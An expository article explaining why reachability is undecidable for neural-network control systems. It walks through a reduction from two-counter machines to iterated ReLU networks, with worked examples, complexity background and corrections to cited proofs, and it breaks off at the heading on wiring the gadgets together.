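# Why reachability is undecidable for systems controlled by neural networks: simulating a two-counter machine with a ReLU network

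## The control loop, the reachability question and what undecidable means

A neural-network control system is a physical or simulated process, called the plant, together with a neural network that controls it. At regular intervals the network receives the plant's current state, such as a position and a speed, and computes the next control input, such as a push on the accelerator. Controllers for nonlinear plants are hard to design by hand, and engineers have long used machine learning to build them. Some are meant for uses where a mistake can kill people. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder, and outputs advice to turn or carry on.

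For a system of this kind, we would naturally want a proof that no permitted starting situation ever leads to a bad one. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, showed that no algorithm can decide whether this is true for every such system, even when the plant is trivial. Their proof makes a neural network behave like a small computer. Following it requires a few definitions from control and the theory of computation.

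### The network, the plant and the loop

A neuron takes numbers x_1, …, x_m, computes a weighted sum c_1x_1 + … + c_mx_m + b with weights c_i and bias b, and applies an activation function to the result. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function that sends y to max(y, 0). A layer is a row of neurons that all receive the same inputs. A feedforward network is a sequence of layers in which each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Here, a ReLU network is a feedforward network whose hidden neurons (all those before the last layer) apply ReLU and whose output neurons return their weighted sum unchanged.

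All weights and biases are rational numbers, that is, fractions of whole numbers. The condition looks fussy, but a question for an algorithm has to fit in a finite file, and most real numbers have no finite description. Nothing requires the weights to come from training. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

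max(x_1, x_2) = max(x_1 − x_2, 0) + max(x_2, 0) − max(−x_2, 0)

The last two terms together make x_2, whatever its sign. The undecidability proof relies on hand-set arithmetic of this sort, on a larger scale.

The plant is a function P. From the present state x, a list of d numbers, and a control input u, a list of c numbers, it gives the next state P(x, u). Starting from an initial state x_0, a network N and a plant P run in a loop:

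u_k = N(x_{k−1}), x_k = P(x_{k−1}, u_k), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Time is discrete, so the motion of the plant between two steps has no place in the model.

In a toy cruise control with invented numbers, the state is a car's speed v in metres per second, and the desired speed is 30. The network has two hidden neurons, h_1 = max(30 − v, 0) and h_2 = max(v − 30, 0), and its output is the control input u = ¼h_1 − ½h_2. The plant adds this input to the speed, so P(v, u) = v + u. The car therefore speeds up gently when it is too slow and brakes harder when it is too fast. Starting from v = 20, the speeds are 20, 22.5, 24.375, 25.78 and so on, approaching 30.

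Other plants are less obliging. Schilling (2023), in *Reachability for neural-network control systems*, uses a car that has to reach the top of a mountain. Its state is a position p and a speed v, and one step of the plant is

v′ = v + (u − 1)F − g·cos(3p), p′ = p + v′,

where F and g are constants for the engine and for gravity.

### Reachability, and safety as its opposite

The reachability question involves two sets of states, the initial set X_0 and the target set φ. The system may start in any state in X_0, and the question is whether it can reach a state in φ. Both sets are polyhedra. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear constraints, which are inequalities of the form a_1x_1 + … + a_dx_d ≤ b with rational a_i and b. It can be a box, half of the whole space, or a single point. For example, the constraints v ≤ 20 and −v ≤ −20 leave only v = 20.

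Write C_{P,N}(x) = P(x, N(x)) for one full turn of the loop. The reachability problem of Schilling and Zimmermann is then as follows.

> Given a ReLU network N, a plant P, an initial polyhedron X_0 and a target polyhedron φ, does (C_{P,N})^k(x_0) lie in φ for some state x_0 in X_0 and some whole number k ≥ 0?

The exponent k is the number of times the loop runs, and it has no upper limit. If the starting point is already in the target, the target counts as reached with k = 0.

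In the cruise control example, let X_0 be the speeds from 20 to 28 and let φ be the speeds of 31 and above. Below 30, each step shrinks the gap 30 − v to three quarters of its size, so the speed always stays below 30 and φ is unreachable. If φ is instead the speeds of 29.9 and above, it is reachable, because from v = 28 the gap after eleven steps is 2·(¾)^11, about 0.08. If φ is the speeds of 30 and above, it is unreachable again, because the speed gets arbitrarily close to 30 but doesn't reach it in any finite number of steps.

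When φ is the set of bad states, the system is safe if, for every x_0 in X_0 and every k, the state after k turns lies outside φ. Safety is the negation of reachability, so an algorithm that always answered one question correctly would also answer the other if we swapped "yes" and "no".

With a cosine in the plant, one might blame the plant for any difficulty in answering, and sometimes rightly. Koiran and Moore had shown in the 1990s that a sufficiently complicated plant makes reachability undecidable with no controller at all. Schilling and Zimmermann shut out this explanation by choosing the plainest plant there is, the copying plant P(x, u) = u. It discards the old state and takes whatever the network outputs as the new one (so c = d). Substituting it into the loop gives

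x_k = P(x_{k−1}, N(x_{k−1})) = N(x_{k−1}).

The control system is now a network N applied repeatedly to its own output, so the state after k steps is N^k(x_0). The network performs any computation that such a system can do. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies the same object, described as a recurrent network that receives no input after its initial state.

### Undecidable problems and the direction of a reduction

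A decision problem is a collection of yes-or-no questions of the same form, usually infinitely many, and each question is called an instance. For reachability, an instance is one network with its plant, initial set and target set. An algorithm decides the problem if it stops with the right answer on every instance. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm decides it.

Undecidability is thus a property of the whole collection of instances. Any single instance has a trivial decider, since either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" answers it correctly. We can also still prove the answer in some particular cases, as the cruise control example shows.

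The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. The problem is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. If some program H always answered this correctly, we could write a second program D that takes the text of a program and runs H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This means H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

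The halting problem is still semi-decidable, which means that some procedure answers "yes" in finite time whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when it is no. For halting, the procedure is to run the program and answer "yes" if it stops. Swapping the answers of a decider for reachability gives a decider for safety, and vice versa, so either both problems are decidable or neither is. Swapping does not work for a semi-decision procedure, because it may never produce a "no" to swap, so one problem can be semi-decidable without the other.

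We can prove that reachability is undecidable by reducing the halting problem to it. This requires an algorithm that translates every program M into a control system S_M, with initial and target sets, such that M halts exactly when S_M reaches its target. If reachability were decidable, we could then determine whether any program M halts by translating it into S_M and checking whether S_M reaches its target. Since the halting problem is undecidable, reachability must be too.

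A translation the other way, from control systems into programs, would only show how to solve reachability given a solution to halting. S_M must also reach its target exactly when M halts. If it reached the target for some M that runs forever, a "yes" from the decider would not establish that M halts. In the proof by Schilling and Zimmermann, the programs M are those of two-counter machines, very simple computers whose halting problem is also undecidable.

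### One pass and unlimited passes

The undecidability comes from running the network repeatedly. For a single pass through a ReLU network, an algorithm can always decide whether some input in one polyhedron produces an output in another. Each hidden neuron has two cases, since it outputs its weighted sum y when y ≥ 0 and outputs 0 when y ≤ 0. Once the case for every neuron is fixed, the network's equations are all linear, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them together with the constraints on input and output. The algorithm can check all 2^n combinations of cases for a network with n hidden neurons.

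We can check by hand whether the cruise-control network can output u ≥ 3 for some speed between 20 and 28, by going through each combination of active and inactive neurons. If h_1 is active and h_2 is not, then u = ¼(30 − v), and u ≥ 3 requires v ≤ 18. The other three combinations all require v ≥ 30, so the network cannot output u ≥ 3 at the permitted speeds. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 ReLU neurons, the same procedure would have to cover 2^300 combinations, roughly 2 × 10^90.

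The one-pass problem is in fact NP-complete. Membership in NP means that every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time; here the list of cases will do. Completeness means in addition that every problem in NP translates into this one in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any problem of that kind. Katz and colleagues put the result forward in 2017 with a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of them an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Their network has one input per variable. For a clause with values q_1, q_2 and q_3 it computes

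1 − max(0, 1 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network then adds up the clauses, and the target is a total equal to their number.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found a flaw in each half of the proof. For membership in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing the input, but they hadn't shown that a suitable input of manageable length exists. The proof can be repaired by guessing the cases and then solving a linear program. A standard bound on the size of solutions to linear programs shows that if a suitable input exists, one of manageable length does too.

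The flaw in the other half was more concrete. Inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force each of them to stand for true or false. The original gadget computed max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and required a result between 0 and ε, which was supposed to confine x to the neighbourhoods of 0 and 1. At x = 2ε the result is 0, and the forbidden value slips through. Sälzer and Lange substituted

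max(½ − x, 0) + max(x − ½, 0) − ½,

which equals 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, credits the complexity of the problem to both papers, and points out that the argument by cases is an instance of a theorem about real addition that Sontag proved in 1985.

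So one pass is hard but decidable. With the copying plant, k passes through N amount to one pass through a network k times as deep, so the method by cases can determine whether the target is reachable in exactly k steps, for any given k. An algorithm can try k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first "yes". Reachability is therefore semi-decidable for the copying plant, and Schilling and Zimmermann prove the same for a much wider class of plants.

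The search never stops when the answer is no. On the cruise control with the target v ≥ 31 it would run forever, although a two-line proof shows that the car never gets there. No algorithm can find such a proof in every case where the target is unreachable. Bournez and colleagues proved that even with at most four neurons in each hidden layer, the problem is NP-complete for one pass and undecidable for unlimited passes. The following sections prove the theorem of Schilling and Zimmermann that no algorithm can tell correctly, for every neural-network control system, whether some permitted start ever leads into the target set, even if the plant only copies the network's output.

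## Choosing the machine to simulate

The reduction needs a machine whose halting problem is undecidable and whose steps are each simple enough for a ReLU network to carry out in one pass. The proof by Schilling and Zimmermann uses a two-counter machine, which only adds 1, subtracts 1 and tests for zero. Programs in an everyday programming language are unsuitable because one step may multiply two numbers or look up an address in memory.

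### The instructions

A two-counter machine is a program of k lines, numbered from 0 to k − 1, that works on two counters, c_0 and c_1. (The letter k no longer stands for the number of turns of the loop.) Each counter holds a non-negative integer with no upper limit. A configuration (pc, c_0, c_1) describes the machine completely at one moment. The program counter, pc, is the number of the next line to run and is not one of the two counters.

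Schilling and Zimmermann define four instructions. For counter 0 they work as follows, and for counter 1 in the same way.

| Instruction on line ℓ | Configuration after (ℓ, c_0, c_1) |
|---|---|
| INC(0) | (ℓ + 1, c_0 + 1, c_1) |
| DEC(0) | (ℓ + 1, max(c_0 − 1, 0), c_1) |
| JZ(0, ℓ′), "jump if zero" | (ℓ′, c_0, c_1) if c_0 = 0, otherwise (ℓ + 1, c_0, c_1) |
| STOP | none |

STOP appears on the last line and nowhere else. Every run begins at (0, 0, 0). Since each configuration before STOP has exactly one successor, a program has exactly one run, which either reaches line k − 1 or continues forever. Programs take no input, so a program that needs a starting value must build it with INC lines.

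### Why two counters are enough

It is not obvious that a two-counter machine can compute anything interesting. The standard model of a computer in this field is the Turing machine. It has a finite program, an unlimited tape of cells that each contain 0 or 1, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time and moves one cell left or right. Turing machines can run any algorithm, and their halting problem is undecidable.

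Minsky (1961), in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"*, proved that a machine with two counters can be universal, meaning able to simulate every Turing machine. Each counter was a tape that the machine could neither write on nor erase. The machine could only move along the tape and detect its end, so the tape stored only the distance of the head from that end. John McCarthy had conjectured that a machine with a few such tapes might be universal. Minsky first proved this with four tapes and then reduced the number to two.

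This version of the idea differs slightly from his. If we cut the Turing machine's tape at the head, each half is a stack, a pile of symbols that we can change only at the top. The top is the cell nearest the head. When the head moves, one symbol moves from one stack to the other.

A stack of 0s and 1s is a number in binary, with the top symbol as the last digit. For example, 110, read from bottom to top, is 6. Putting a 1 on top gives 1101, or 13, which is 2·6 + 1. Taking it off means dividing 13 by 2, and the remainder, 1, is the symbol that came off. The stack operations thus become doubling and halving. A counter can only change by 1 at a time, so to double or halve it we need another counter as scratch space. The two stacks therefore need four counters, whose values we can call a, b, c and d.

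The last step is to pack all four into the single number

n = 2^a · 3^b · 5^c · 7^d.

A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so n determines a, b, c and d. We add 1 to b by multiplying n by 3, and subtract 1 by dividing n by 3. b is zero exactly when n is not divisible by 3. One of the two actual counters holds n, and the other is scratch space. Richard Lipton points out in his blog post *Minsky Did Theory* (2009) that the encoding can handle more than four counters by using more primes.

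Multiplication by 2 goes like this. In Minsky's notation, every instruction names the line that follows it:

- A: subtract 1 from c_0 and go to B; if c_0 is 0, go to D instead.
- B: add 1 to c_1 and go to C.
- C: add 1 to c_1 and go to A.
- D: subtract 1 from c_1 and go to E; if c_1 is 0, the routine is finished.
- E: add 1 to c_0 and go to D.

Let a = 1, b = 1 and c = d = 0, so n = 6. Lines A to C take the counters through (6, 0), (5, 2), (4, 4), (3, 6), (2, 8), (1, 10) and (0, 12). Lines D and E then move the 12 back to the first counter, giving (12, 0). Since 12 = 2^2 · 3, the routine has raised a from 1 to 2 and left b unchanged. The first loop takes 3n + 1 steps and the second takes 4n + 1, so adding 1 to a takes 7n + 2 = 44 steps.

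Division works in the opposite direction. To divide by 3, the program subtracts 3 from c_0 for every 1 that it adds to c_1. If c_0 runs out in the middle of a group of three, n was not divisible by 3. The program can tell the remainder from the line on which this happens, so it can rebuild n. The same routine therefore divides n and tests whether b is zero. To double a packed counter, the program multiplies and divides repeatedly. It replaces every factor 2 in n by two factors 5, and then every 5 by a 2, so that 2^3 becomes 5^6 and then 2^6. The Turing machine's program needs no counter, because the current line number can represent the machine's state.

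Rich Schroeppel proved in 1970 that no two-counter machine can turn a number N in one of its counters into 2^N, as Beeler, Gosper and Schroeppel (1972) report in *HAKMEM*. The input therefore has to be encoded before it enters the machine. This restriction doesn't matter for the halting problem, because given a Turing machine and the contents of its tape, we can compute the initial value of n ourselves and begin the program with n lines of INC(0).

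A single counter would not be enough, because a counter is a stack with only one kind of symbol, and the halting problem for machines with a single stack is decidable (Lipton's post *Minsky The Theorist*, 2016).

### The cost of counting

The packed numbers are enormous. If the ten cells to the left of the head all contain 1, the left stack is the number 1023, and n is at least 2^1023, about 9 × 10^307. Multiplying n by 2 takes 7n steps.

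Two steps of the simulation each make the numbers exponentially larger. The first writes the tape as a number, which can be as large as 2^m − 1 for a tape of m cells. In *Counter Machines and Counter Languages*, Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg (1968) showed that, if we may use as many counters as we like, counter machines whose counters stay within S recognise the same sets of words as Turing machines that use about log S cells. The second step packs several counters into one, which turns a number a into 2^a.

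Fischer and his co-authors also proved that an exponential slowdown is unavoidable for counter machines that read their input once, from left to right. Their example is the set of words of odd length n, made of 0s and 1s, that read the same backwards. After reading the first m symbols, where m is about n/2, a machine must have a different combination of internal state and counter values for each of the 2^m possible beginnings, or it would later treat two different beginnings alike. With q internal states and r counters, none of them above t, there are at most q(t + 1)^r such combinations. So t must grow at least as fast as 2^(m/r), and since a counter changes by at most 1 per step, the running time must grow at least as fast as 2^(n/2r). A Turing machine with two tapes needs only time proportional to n, because it can copy the word and compare the copy with the original in the opposite direction.

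None of this undermines a proof of undecidability, which requires only that the slow run ends if and only if the original run does.

### A missing jump

Each of Minsky's instructions specifies which line to execute next. The instructions in the table above continue to the next line, except when JZ tests a counter that is zero. Because of this difference, the halting problem is decidable for two-counter machines that use only the instructions in the table.

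Suppose that at some moment both counters are at least k, the number of lines in the program. As long as no JZ test succeeds, the program moves down one line per step, so it reaches STOP after at most k − 1 steps. Each step lowers a counter by at most 1, so both counters stay above zero until then. Every JZ test therefore fails, and the program stops.

In an endless run, then, at least one counter is below k at every moment. A number below k has only k possible values, so a longer program could track it through line numbers instead of a counter. Only one unbounded counter is left, so the machine is in effect a one-counter machine.

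We can turn this into an explicit algorithm. Run the program, keep a list of all configurations so far, and after each step look for two moments with the same line number and the same value of one counter, such that the other counter either

- has the same value at both moments, or
- is larger at the second moment and was never zero from the first to the second.

If the program reaches STOP, answer "halts". If such a pair turns up, answer "runs forever".

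The second answer is right because the program must repeat itself after such a pair. If both counters have the same values as before, the whole configuration has repeated. If one counter has grown, the tests on it failed the first time and will fail again because it now starts higher, while the tests on the other counter give the same results as before. The program therefore executes the same lines and the counter grows by the same amount, and this repeats forever.

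It remains to show that every endless run produces such a pair. If a configuration recurs, we have one. If none recurs, the run eventually stops visiting configurations in which both counters are at most k, since there are only finitely many. From then on, one counter is above k and the other is below k. The same counter stays above k, because a counter above k cannot drop below k in one step. This larger counter eventually rises above any given bound and stays there, while the line number and the smaller counter have fewer than k² combinations. Some combination must therefore recur with a higher value in the larger counter, which gives a pair of the second kind.

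A three-line program illustrates the algorithm: 0 INC(0); 1 JZ(1, 0); 2 STOP. Counter 1 is always zero, so line 1 always jumps back to line 0, and the run begins (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0). The second and fourth configurations have the same line and the same c_1, and between them c_0 rises from 1 to 2 without reaching zero, so the algorithm can return "runs forever" after three steps.

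So Minsky's theorem does not apply to the machine as Schilling and Zimmermann define it, although they cite him for the undecidability of its halting problem. Their instructions are not enough even for his doubling routine, because for large n it has to jump back to line A while both counters are large, and JZ cannot do that. The same list of instructions appears in the preprint, in the text they presented at the ISoLA conference in 2024, and in the slides of Schilling's 2023 talk, which refer to a 1963 paper by John Shepherdson and Howard Sturgis for it. The list in that paper does include an unconditional jump.

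Adding one instruction closes this gap in the definition. GOTO(ℓ′) takes the machine from (ℓ, c_0, c_1) to (ℓ′, c_0, c_1), whatever the counters contain. Both of Minsky's instruction forms then translate directly. "Add 1 to counter i and go to line m" becomes INC(i), GOTO(m). "Subtract 1 from counter i and go to m, or go to m′ if it is zero" becomes JZ(i, m′), DEC(i), GOTO(m). The halting problem for two-counter machines with GOTO is therefore undecidable. The rest of the proof stays the same, except that the network needs one more gadget, a small group of neurons that does a single job. This gadget only has to change the line number and leave the counters alone.

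Another way to repair the definition is to add a third counter that always stays at zero. JZ on that counter would be an unconditional jump, but the network would need a fourth input and output. Jumping when a counter is *not* zero would also work, and Beeler and colleagues list this jump for their two-counter machines. A program can then add 1 to a counter, jump because the counter is not zero, and subtract the 1 on arrival. (If the program can also reach the same place without a jump, it adds 1 on that path too.) Hobbyists who design tiny programming languages have known about the problem for some time. *Minsky machine*, an entry in their wiki Esolang, says that two registers suffice "as long as there are unconditional jumps". In *Minimal TC program machines*, a table by Salpynx, a user of the same wiki, gives three registers as the minimum without such a jump and two with it.

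### A program of seven lines

The program below uses all five instructions and is small enough to trace by hand. It puts 2 into counter 0 and then moves that value into counter 1, one unit at a time.

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | INC(0) |
| 1 | INC(0) |
| 2 | JZ(0, 6) |
| 3 | DEC(0) |
| 4 | INC(1) |
| 5 | GOTO(2) |
| 6 | STOP |

Here k = 7, and the run takes 11 steps.

| Step | Instruction | Configuration afterwards |
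|---|---|---|
| start | | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | INC(0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | INC(0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| 3 | JZ(0, 6), no jump | (3, 2, 0) |
| 4 | DEC(0) | (4, 1, 0) |
| 5 | INC(1) | (5, 1, 1) |
| 6 | GOTO(2) | (2, 1, 1) |
| 7 | JZ(0, 6), no jump | (3, 1, 1) |
| 8 | DEC(0) | (4, 0, 1) |
| 9 | INC(1) | (5, 0, 2) |
| 10 | GOTO(2) | (2, 0, 2) |
| 11 | JZ(0, 6), jump | (6, 0, 2) |

After step 5 the machine is at (5, 1, 1) and has to return to line 2. Neither counter is zero, so if line 5 were a JZ on either counter, the program would fall through to STOP with half its work undone. The network for this program must map each triple in the last column to the one below it.

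### Tapes instead of counters

Researchers had made neural networks simulate computers long before 2024. A network with a fixed number of neurons has to store the computer's unlimited memory in the numbers that its neurons output. Neurons that output only 0 or 1 can't do this, because a fixed number of them has only finitely many states. The numbers can either become very large, as in a counter, or stay small and gain more and more digits after the point.

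*Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) starts from a machine with three stacks, each containing copies of a single symbol, so each stack works as a counter. The network stores the height of each stack as a fraction between 0 and 1. Its activation function σ is a ReLU capped at 1, so σ(y) is 0 when y is below 0, y when y is between 0 and 1, and 1 when y is above 1. The network simulates a universal Turing machine with fewer than 10^5 neurons, which Siegelmann and Sontag call far more than sufficient.

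Jordan Pollack had described a universal network in 1987, but its neurons multiplied signals together, and many in the field thought that this was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that weighted sums are enough. Suppose that q is a stored value between 0 and 1, and that a control signal s, either 0 or 1, determines whether to use it. A product s·q would do the job, and so does

σ(q + s − 1),

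which is q when s = 1 and 0 when s = 0. The −1 suppresses any value that q can have.

A year later, in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), Siegelmann and Sontag replaced the three one-symbol stacks with two stacks of 0s and 1s, which represent the two halves of a Turing machine's tape. Their network simulates a universal machine with 1,058 neurons. If the Turing machine takes T steps, the network takes 4T steps, plus a time proportional to the length of the input. In the 1995 journal version, they reduced the network to 886 neurons and made it run in real time, with one network step for each machine step.

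The closest predecessor of Schilling and Zimmermann's construction is a conference paper, *Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hyötyniemi, 1996). Hyötyniemi used plain ReLU neurons and let their values grow without limit. He translated programs in a small language with four instructions: do nothing, add 1 to a variable, subtract 1 from a variable, and jump if a variable is not zero. The jump condition can be seen from his example, a three-row program that moves the value of x into y. The program starts at row 3, which has to send it back to row 1 while x is not zero. His language therefore doesn't have the gap described above.

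Hyötyniemi's network has a neuron for each variable and one for each line of the program, plus two more for each conditional jump. The example needs seven neurons. A single 1 moves among the line neurons to mark the current line, and the program has ended when the 1 disappears. Hyötyniemi concluded that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and initial state, whether the process will stop. In the terms used here, his network is a control system with the copying plant and one hidden layer, and the end of the program is a linear condition on the system's state. His construction therefore already offered a sound way to prove that reachability is undecidable with the copying plant, and Schilling and Zimmermann describe the value of their own encoding as mainly pedagogical.

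They store the line number as a single number, so three inputs and three outputs suffice for a program of any length, whereas Hyötyniemi's state grows with the program. But with this encoding, their network needs several layers to identify the current line.

Counters also keep the proof short. All values are whole numbers, so we can check each gadget by going through a few cases, and we don't have to track the digits of fractions. An instruction changes a counter by at most 1, so the network can update the counter by adding or subtracting a signal that is 1 on that instruction's line and 0 on all others. It never has to switch a counter off. Siegelmann and Sontag's way of switching a value off would fail here, since subtracting 1 does not suppress a counter that contains 500.

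Tapes are the better choice when time matters. A simulation that slows a computation down only by a constant factor also transfers results about time-limited computations, and Siegelmann and Sontag pointed out that they could transfer NP-completeness to questions about networks this way. With two counters, even a short Turing machine computation becomes an extremely long one, so we can learn almost nothing from the reduction about what a network can reach within a given number of steps.

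## Building the network: the line indicator, the instruction gadgets and the wiring

For a two-counter machine with k lines, we need a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs that turns each configuration (pc, c_0, c_1) into the next one. Schilling and Zimmermann's network first identifies the line pc refers to, then runs one gadget per line, and finally combines the results. We can read every weight and bias off the program, so the network needs no training.

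All the weights and biases are whole numbers, so whole-number inputs give whole-number outputs. The three numbers in a configuration are never negative, which makes it easy to keep a value for later layers. A neuron receives only the outputs of the layer before, but a neuron with a single input of weight 1 and no bias passes on any value v ≥ 0 unchanged, because max(v, 0) = v. We call such a neuron a carrier. A value needed several layers later goes through one carrier in each layer in between.

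### The line indicator

For each line ℓ from 0 to k − 2, the network computes a line indicator a_ℓ, which is 1 if pc = ℓ and 0 if pc is any other whole number. It takes three neurons, one after the other:

h_1 = max(pc − ℓ + 1, 0)

h_2 = max(h_1 − 1, 0)

a_ℓ = max(h_1 − 2h_2, 0)

The value h_1 is 0 before line ℓ and takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on from line ℓ, and h_2 is the same count starting one line later. Subtracting h_2 from h_1 twice gives 1, 0, −1, −2 and so on from line ℓ, and the last ReLU replaces the negative numbers with 0. Subtracting it only once would give 1 on line ℓ and on every later line.

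| pc | h_1 | h_2 | h_1 − 2h_2 | a_ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ − 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ + 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ + 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The third neuron takes both h_1 and h_2 as inputs, so a carrier in the second layer has to pass h_1 on. The biases −ℓ + 1 and −1 and the weight −2 match the paper's drawing of this gadget.

### Why the test works only on whole numbers

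If pc could be any real number, the same three neurons would compute

a_ℓ = max(1 − |pc − ℓ|, 0).

The indicator for line ℓ rises linearly from 0 at pc = ℓ − 1 to 1 at pc = ℓ, then falls linearly back to 0 at pc = ℓ + 1. At pc = ℓ + 0.3, it is 0.7 and the indicator for line ℓ + 1 is 0.3, so the network would carry out a mixture of the two lines' instructions.

Different weights can make the tent narrower, but no ReLU network can shrink it to a single point. Weighted sums and ReLU are both continuous, so any finite combination of them is too, while a function that is 1 at ℓ and 0 at every other real number jumps at ℓ. But the indicator only has to be right at whole numbers, so it can slope between one whole number and the next.

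Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe this need for gaps in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, where the encoding has to create them. They store a string of bits as a number between 0 and 1, and their network has to read the first digit. In ordinary binary, the first digit is 0 below ½ and 1 from ½ upwards, so a function that reads it has to jump at ½. They instead write the number in base 4 and allow only the digits 1 and 3. Numbers that begin with 1 then lie between ¼ and ½, and those that begin with 3 between ¾ and 1. A continuous function can climb from one value to the other in the gap between ½ and ¾.

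Continuity is easy to overlook in a proof of this kind. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), which is about checking groups of agents controlled by neural networks, points out in a footnote that an earlier undecidability proof had built the floor function out of ReLUs. That construction cannot be right, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, while the floor function rounds down to a whole number and so jumps at every whole number. The 2025 paper's own proof avoids the problem by using a copying plant with a recurrent network as its controller and relying on the known simulations of Turing machines.

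*Primitive Recursion without Composition* (2026) states the whole-number condition openly. It uses the threshold test

max(t, 0) − max(t − 1, 0),

which is 0 for every whole number t ≤ 0 and 1 for every whole number t ≥ 1. The proof that the resulting network is exact assumes that t is a whole number at every step of the run. The network for a two-counter machine meets the same condition because it starts at (0, 0, 0) and has only whole-number weights.

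### The instruction gadgets

Each line except STOP gets its own instruction gadget, which receives pc, c_0, c_1 and the indicator a_ℓ for its line. The gadget has to output the next configuration if a_ℓ = 1 and the configuration it received if a_ℓ = 0. The formulas below are for instructions on counter 0. For counter 1, we swap the two counters.

INC(0) adds the indicator to the counter and to the line number:

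c_0′ = c_0 + a_ℓ, c_1′ = c_1, pc′ = pc + a_ℓ.

All its weights are 1. On line ℓ both sums go up by 1, and on any other line they stay as they were.

DEC(0) subtracts the indicator from the counter:

c_0′ = max(c_0 − a_ℓ, 0), c_1′ = c_1, pc′ = pc + a_ℓ.

The ReLU turns 0 − 1 into 0, so the gadget needs nothing extra to keep a counter at zero from going negative. When the gadget is inactive, the formula reduces to max(c_0, 0), which is c_0.

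JZ(0, ℓ′) should jump only if two conditions hold at once: the machine is on line ℓ, and counter 0 is zero. The gadget first turns the counter into a 0 or a 1, and then combines the result with the indicator:

z_ℓ = max(1 − c_0, 0)

g_ℓ = max(z_ℓ + a_ℓ − 1, 0)

pc′ = pc + a_ℓ + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1)g_ℓ

Both counters pass through unchanged. The number z_ℓ is 1 if the counter is 0, and 0 otherwise. Adding two values that are each 0 or 1 and subtracting 1 gives a positive number only if both are 1, so g_ℓ is a logical "and".

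| pc | c_0 | z_ℓ | a_ℓ | g_ℓ | pc′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ℓ′ |
| ℓ | 1 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 | ℓ + 1 |
| another line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | pc |
| another line | 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | pc |

This is the switch that Siegelmann and Sontag used for fractions, and it works here because z_ℓ and a_ℓ are never larger than 1.

Like the line indicator, the zero test relies on whole-number inputs. A counter of ½ would give z_ℓ = ½. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) also uses ReLU networks to operate a machine's counters. Its zero test checks equality with a tolerance of ⅓, which works because different whole numbers are at least 1 apart.

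The jump has weight ℓ′ − ℓ − 1 because the gadget can only add to pc. Without a jump, the gadget moves pc from ℓ to ℓ + 1. With a jump, it must also add the difference between ℓ′ and ℓ + 1. Each gadget belongs to one line, so both line numbers are known when we build the network, and the weight is fixed and is negative for a backward jump.

The paper's drawing of this gadget has ℓ′ − ℓ − 2 instead. With the connections above, that weight would send the machine to line ℓ′ − 1. It looks like a slip, since the table of outputs next to the drawing correctly gives ℓ′ and the slides of Schilling's 2023 talk have the right weight. If we copied the drawing, JZ(0, 6) on line 2 of the seven-line program from the previous section would jump to line 5, where GOTO(2) sends the machine back to line 2. The network would repeat these two steps forever, even though the machine it simulates stops.

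GOTO(ℓ′), the instruction that the machine needs in addition to the original three, is simpler than JZ because it has no condition to test. We replace g_ℓ by a_ℓ in the formula for JZ, and the result is

pc′ = pc + a_ℓ + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1)a_ℓ = pc + (ℓ′ − ℓ)a_ℓ.

The GOTO gadget leaves both counters unchanged. On line ℓ it outputs ℓ + (ℓ′ − ℓ) = ℓ′, whatever the counters contain. A GOTO to its own line has weight 0, so it correctly changes nothing.

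The outputs of the four gadgets are as follows. In every case c_1′ = c_1.

| Gadget for line ℓ | Case | c_0′ | pc′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | pc = ℓ | c_0 + 1 | ℓ + 1 |
| INC(0) | pc ≠ ℓ | c_0 | pc |
| DEC(0) | pc = ℓ | max(c_0 − 1, 0) | ℓ + 1 |
| DEC(0) | pc ≠ ℓ | c_0 | pc |
| JZ(0, ℓ′) | pc = ℓ and c_0 = 0 | 0 | ℓ′ |
| JZ(0, ℓ′) | pc = ℓ and c_0 > 0 | c_0 | ℓ + 1 |
| JZ(0, ℓ′) | pc ≠ ℓ | c_0 | pc |
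| GOTO(ℓ′) | pc = ℓ | c_0 | ℓ′ |
| GOTO(ℓ′) | pc ≠ ℓ | c_0 | pc |

### Wiring the gadgets together

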